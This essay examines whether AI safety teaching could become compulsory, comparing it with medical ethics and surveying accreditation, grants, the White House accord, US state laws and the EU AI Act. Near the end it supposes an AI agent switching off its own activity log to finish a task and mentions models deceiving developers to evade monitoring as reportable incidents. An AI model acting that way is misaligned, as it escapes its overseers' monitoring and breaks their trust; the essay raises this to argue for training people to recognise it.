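The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some prominent members of that community have since turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

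In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the *International AI Safety Report*, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must get there before its less responsible rivals. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to far more information and resources than outsiders have.

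Bengio is also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Recruiting doesn't make him wrong, and it gives people who leave somewhere to go. Joe Benton explains a similar choice in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and he left for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems.

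The main argument for joining or staying at an AI company is that much of the important work on safety, governance and security happens there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests some company jobs for this reason. Its overall answer in a 2024 version was "it's complicated", because the merits depend on the role and the company. The organisation had become more worried about such jobs over the previous year, and it wrote this before the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

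Some jobs inside a company also influence a model directly, and outside organisations could not offer quite the same ones. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a major funder of AI safety to Anthropic, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

Much of this disagreement depends on who would replace the person who leaves. A safety researcher's resignation would change little inside the company if the replacement were equally able and equally worried, but it might make the company more dangerous if the replacement cared less about safety. Departures would slow a company only if many people left together or if those leaving were hard to replace, so Bengio's appeal to a whole group makes more sense than advice to one person. Senior staff also have more to offer outside, because independent organisations seem to need experienced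 people more than new graduates.

AI safety graduates who join AI companies get their whole salary from them, and often shares too, which is a closer tie than the consulting fees that critics of bioethics objected to. A commenter in the forum thread *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that encouraging idealistic people to join AI companies weakened universities, which could otherwise have supplied independent critics and government advisers. The commenter gives no figures, but universities that want to teach AI safety already rely on the companies for some of their teachers, as Harvard did for most of its guest lecturers.

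## What could make AI safety teaching compulsory, and how does AI differ from medicine?

Almost everyone who takes an AI safety course in 2026 has chosen to. Medical ethics became compulsory because outside bodies could withhold something that schools, doctors and scientists needed, such as accreditation, a licence or a grant. AI safety teaching would become compulsory if some organisation had similar power over universities or AI companies and used it to require training.

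### Degrees, examinations and grants

ABET, which accredits American computing degrees, is the nearest equivalent to the accreditor of medical schools, and it could add AI safety to the ethics it already requires. But graduates of an unaccredited American medical school can't get a licence, while a computer science department can operate without ABET's approval. A new requirement would apply only to departments that want accreditation, which may not be the ones that train the most AI developers.

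University committees could also ask what a new AI major teaches about safety before they approve it, a process that can take one or two years. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* found that 249 of 569 institutions (44%) had at least one AI programme by April 2026. However, the most common type of programme is a concentration within an existing degree, probably because departments need fewer approvals to create one.

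State legislatures can also influence what public universities teach. A New Jersey bill that went to committee in February 2026 would have the state's Secretary of Higher Education draw up model AI curricula for public colleges. Bills in Mississippi and Georgia would require students to study computing to graduate from high school. These bills concern AI or computing in general, and a college could presumably ignore a model curriculum. But a legislature that can require computing could also require AI safety.

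Nobody needs a licence to build AI, so the field has no counterpart to the medical licensing examinations. Software engineering shows how hard it would be to create one. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the examinations for American engineering licences, introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get it.

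Voluntary certificates are easier to introduce. In 2025 ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, launched one called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold an auditing qualification. A certificate in checking an organisation's controls over its AI does not prove that the holder can judge whether a new model would deceive its testers, which is a different skill. A certificate becomes compulsory in practice only when a law, a regulator or a large customer treats it as proof of competence.

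Funders could act quickly. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requires research ethics training but lets universities decide its content, so a university could require an AI safety session for its NSF-funded computer scientists next term without waiting for a new rule. Very few are likely to do so unprompted, since most used online modules when NSF gave them the choice.

The bigger limitation is that a condition on federal grants would reach professors and doctoral students but few of the people who build AI companies' most capable models, because the companies fund those models themselves. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving could also set conditions, but many of the people they pay already work on safety.

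### Rules on AI companies

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

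The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

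None of the published commitments mentions training. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring them by signing a contract on December 31. Voluntary commitments can still matter. Most of the growth in hospital ethics committees followed endorsements from medical associations and came years before the hospital accreditor required anything.

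Three states have binding laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). According to the law firm Cooley (2026), such laws usually require assessing risks, publishing reports on models, maintaining a risk management framework, and reporting incidents.

Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Some of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

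Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the Illinois duties in detail and lists no duty to train staff. The closest is a duty to tell employees who handle serious safety risks about their rights and responsibilities as whistleblowers.

Training could still become an obligation through the companies' own frameworks. Illinois will require each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" and to follow the framework it publishes. If the leading companies came to see safety training as good practice and wrote it into their frameworks, a company that skipped the training could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This would not need a new law, but it would depend on companies choosing to include training.

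Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, as the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains. According to The National Law Review, enforcement was due to begin on 3 August 2026.

The EU weakened the rule a week before that date. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The new Article 4, in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators explained that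 a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, reports that no course or certificate guarantees compliance by itself. AI Campus, a German learning platform, still offers free courses to help organisations comply, including "EU AI Act Essentials" (*EU AI Act*, 2026).

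The new Article 4 is as loosely worded as NSF's rule on research ethics. It also concerns the sensible use of AI more than the dangers of building it, so a company could comply without mentioning models that evade human control. A board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, which could change this a little. If it recommended safety training for people who develop advanced models, companies would have some reason to provide it, but they still wouldn't have to show that anyone had learned from it.

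| Lever | Nearest AI counterpart | Legal force | State in December 2026 | Must anyone learn AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree accreditation | ABET's criteria for computing degrees | Departments can opt out | In force, covers ethics | No |
| Professional examinations | Certificates such as ISACA's | None | Available since 2025 | No |
| Funders' conditions | Research ethics training | Condition of some federal grants | In force | Only if a university includes it |
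| Rules on organisations | White House accord | Voluntary | Teams and auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No |
| | California and New York laws | Binding | California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027 | No |
| | Illinois law | Binding | Audits from 1 January 2028 | No, but auditors must be competent |
| | Article 4 of the EU AI Act | Binding, weakened in July 2026 | In force | No, only general AI literacy |

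### Could auditors become AI's ethics committees?

The hospital accreditation standard produced many part-time committee members but few trained ethicists. Illinois has stricter requirements for its auditors, who must have "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety", Morrison Foerster reports. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

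Morrison Foerster's summary of the law mentions no test of competence for auditors. A developer choosing an auditor will want evidence that would satisfy the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, and a recognised certificate would be a convenient form of it. If such a certificate emerged, AI safety would have an examination that affected people's careers, and courses would start to prepare students for it. But the examination would cover only auditors, not the developers whose work they check.

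The auditors hired under the accord will start a year before the Illinois rules on competence and independence apply. The auditors the six companies choose will probably shape what people later expect of an AI safety audit, including the skills it requires.

The accord and the Illinois audits may not create many jobs. Thousands of American hospitals had to set up some process for ethical problems, but the accord covers six companies. The Illinois audits cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. If ten companies each had 20 people on an internal safety team and paid for 20 auditors, that would make 400 jobs. Weronika Żurek estimates that research programmes may produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone, at least five times as many. Existing staff and large accounting firms would also take some of the 400 jobs.

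A small number of auditors could still affect many engineers. If an auditor asks to see how a team handled a worrying test result, the team will start to keep records of such results, and its members may start to think about them earlier. But auditors may not ask. Hospital inspectors usually checked only that an ethics policy existed. An Illinois auditor could do the same with a safety framework, and a company that had promised little in its framework would pass easily.

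Auditors who are both competent and independent may also be hard to find. Many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked at the companies that build them, and some still own shares. The Illinois rule on financial interests could prevent them from auditing a former employer. Universities and independent evaluators would then have good reason to train auditors themselves, which seems the most likely way for the new rules to increase demand for AI safety teaching.

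### How AI development differs from medicine

AI engineers don't need a licence, which weakens any training requirement placed on individuals. A medical student who refuses to take the ethics course can't become a doctor, and a doctor can lose their licence for misconduct. An AI engineer who has never studied safety can get the same job as one who has, unless the employer cares about it. A few large employers could make up for much of this by asking for the training when they hire.

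Many AI developers are also partly self-taught, or came from physics, mathematics or another field. A compulsory module in computer science degrees would miss them and everyone who has already graduated. This is an argument for training at work, where an employer can reach all of its staff whatever they studied. It was also mostly in mid-career that American doctors changed their views on telling patients they had cancer.

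AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which makes change easier in one respect. More than 150 medical schools and thousands of hospitals each had to adopt ethics separately. Six AI companies agreed on deadlines for safety teams and auditors at a single meeting, and they could agree just as quickly to train everyone who works on their most capable models. But the companies would then choose the teachers and the syllabus, and could leave out the question of whether they should be building these models at all. Universities are slower but more independent. An agreement among six American companies also would not cover developers elsewhere.

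When doctors harm someone, it is usually a person they have met. The patient or the family can refuse the treatment, complain, or sue. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, the victim may never have dealt with the company that trained it. The Illinois law gives victims no right to sue under it, and it defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most ordinary harm from AI is far below that threshold.

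This takes away much of the pressure that made ethics matter to doctors, so a course alone will probably do less. It also makes developers' own judgement more important, because the people at risk aren't present to object. An engineer may have to speak up for them against colleagues who want to release the model.

The Glasgow study found that medical ethics courses have done a poor job of teaching students to speak up against a colleague. AI engineers who speak up have only narrow legal protection. The Illinois law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on training speed and notices something alarming may not qualify. Courses that encourage such engineers to object should tell them this.

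An AI safety course also goes out of date much faster than an ethics course. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, observe that regulation and AI capabilities both change faster than universities revise their curricula. In September 2025 they listed ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as examples of advanced systems, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer flagship models since. Any course that taught the original Article 4 in spring 2026 was out of date by August. If a new degree takes a year or two to approve, its syllabus could be out of date when the first students arrive.

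Fast-changing content is a strong argument against a fixed national examination but a weaker one against teaching, because some of the material lasts. Weuts and colleagues describe AI systems as agents that follow instructions but may miss what people meant by them. They sort the resulting failures by source: the data, the goals, the way a system generalises from its training, the people using it, and the oversight. A student who understands why a system might pursue the wrong goal can apply the idea to next year's model, even if the examples from class are obsolete. Practice in making decisions should last as well.

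There is less agreement about the core of AI safety than there was about medical ethics in 1985, when the DeCamp group agreed on a minimum curriculum. Universities don't even agree on the core of AI. In the 66 majors that *Mapping AI Programs* analysed, the required AI teaching ranged from 3 to 42 credits in a 120-credit degree. Only 21 required a general AI course, a machine learning course and an ethics course.

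Weuts and colleagues see a consensus forming about AI ethics, around principles such as fairness, privacy, human oversight, respect for human rights, and "technical robustness and safety". Safety is one of several items on that list, while the well-known AI safety courses mostly cover alignment and related technical problems. Teachers from the two traditions would therefore write very different syllabuses for the same subject.

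Medical accreditors avoided such disagreements by requiring the subject and letting schools choose the topics. The same approach could be used for AI safety, though some departments would meet the requirement with a couple of lectures. Educators may find it easier to agree on a teaching method than on a list of topics. Of the six courses that Zare and colleagues examined, those built around cases or projects best linked the technical system to the harm and to the skills needed to deal with it.

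AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. Medicine in the 1980s had no equivalent. Human doctors provided medical care, so an ethics course could influence it. If AI agents run most of the experiments, their conduct depends on how their developers trained them, and a seminar for human engineers affects that conduct only through the decisions those engineers still make.

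This makes broad teaching less valuable and makes it more important to teach a few groups, such as the people who decide how models should behave and those who check the models' work. An engineer who supervises a hundred agents has more influence than one who writes code, and needs to know when to distrust a result that looks fine. Timing is also a problem, because students who entered a four-year degree with a compulsory safety course in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2031, and the work may have changed completely by then.

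### Is teaching the wrong lever?

Many of these differences support the view that compulsory teaching is a poor use of effort. On this view, the danger comes from competition between companies, and a course would tell the people involved nothing new, as the case of Anthropic's senior staff suggests. Doctors changed their conduct most clearly when courts and regulators changed the consequences, and the rules on AI companies will start to apply years before any compulsory course produces graduates. Compulsory teaching might even do harm if companies could point to their training programmes whenever someone asked for tighter rules.

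I think this is right about teaching as a substitute for rules.

The case against teaching that helps people carry out the rules is weaker, because the new laws rely on companies and governments having staff who can recognise problems.

Training could help AI companies comply with incident reporting laws. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent has switched off its own activity log to finish a task. An engineer who has studied deceptive behaviour in models may see that this could be reportable. Another may treat it as a bug, turn the log back on and tell nobody,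 so the company could miss the deadline even though nobody meant to hide anything.

Regulators need the same knowledge. Large developers will have to send the Illinois emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The agency will need staff who can tell a serious assessment from an empty one, and graduates who know AI safety would be useful there.

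This reply supports a narrower requirement than most advocates of AI safety courses want. It justifies training auditors, internal safety teams, regulators and engineers who work directly on the most capable models, who can all apply what they learn to their work. It gives much less support to a compulsory course for every computer science student, since most will never train a large model or face a reporting deadline. The case for teaching them has to depend on slower effects, such as a larger pool of people who might later move into safety work.
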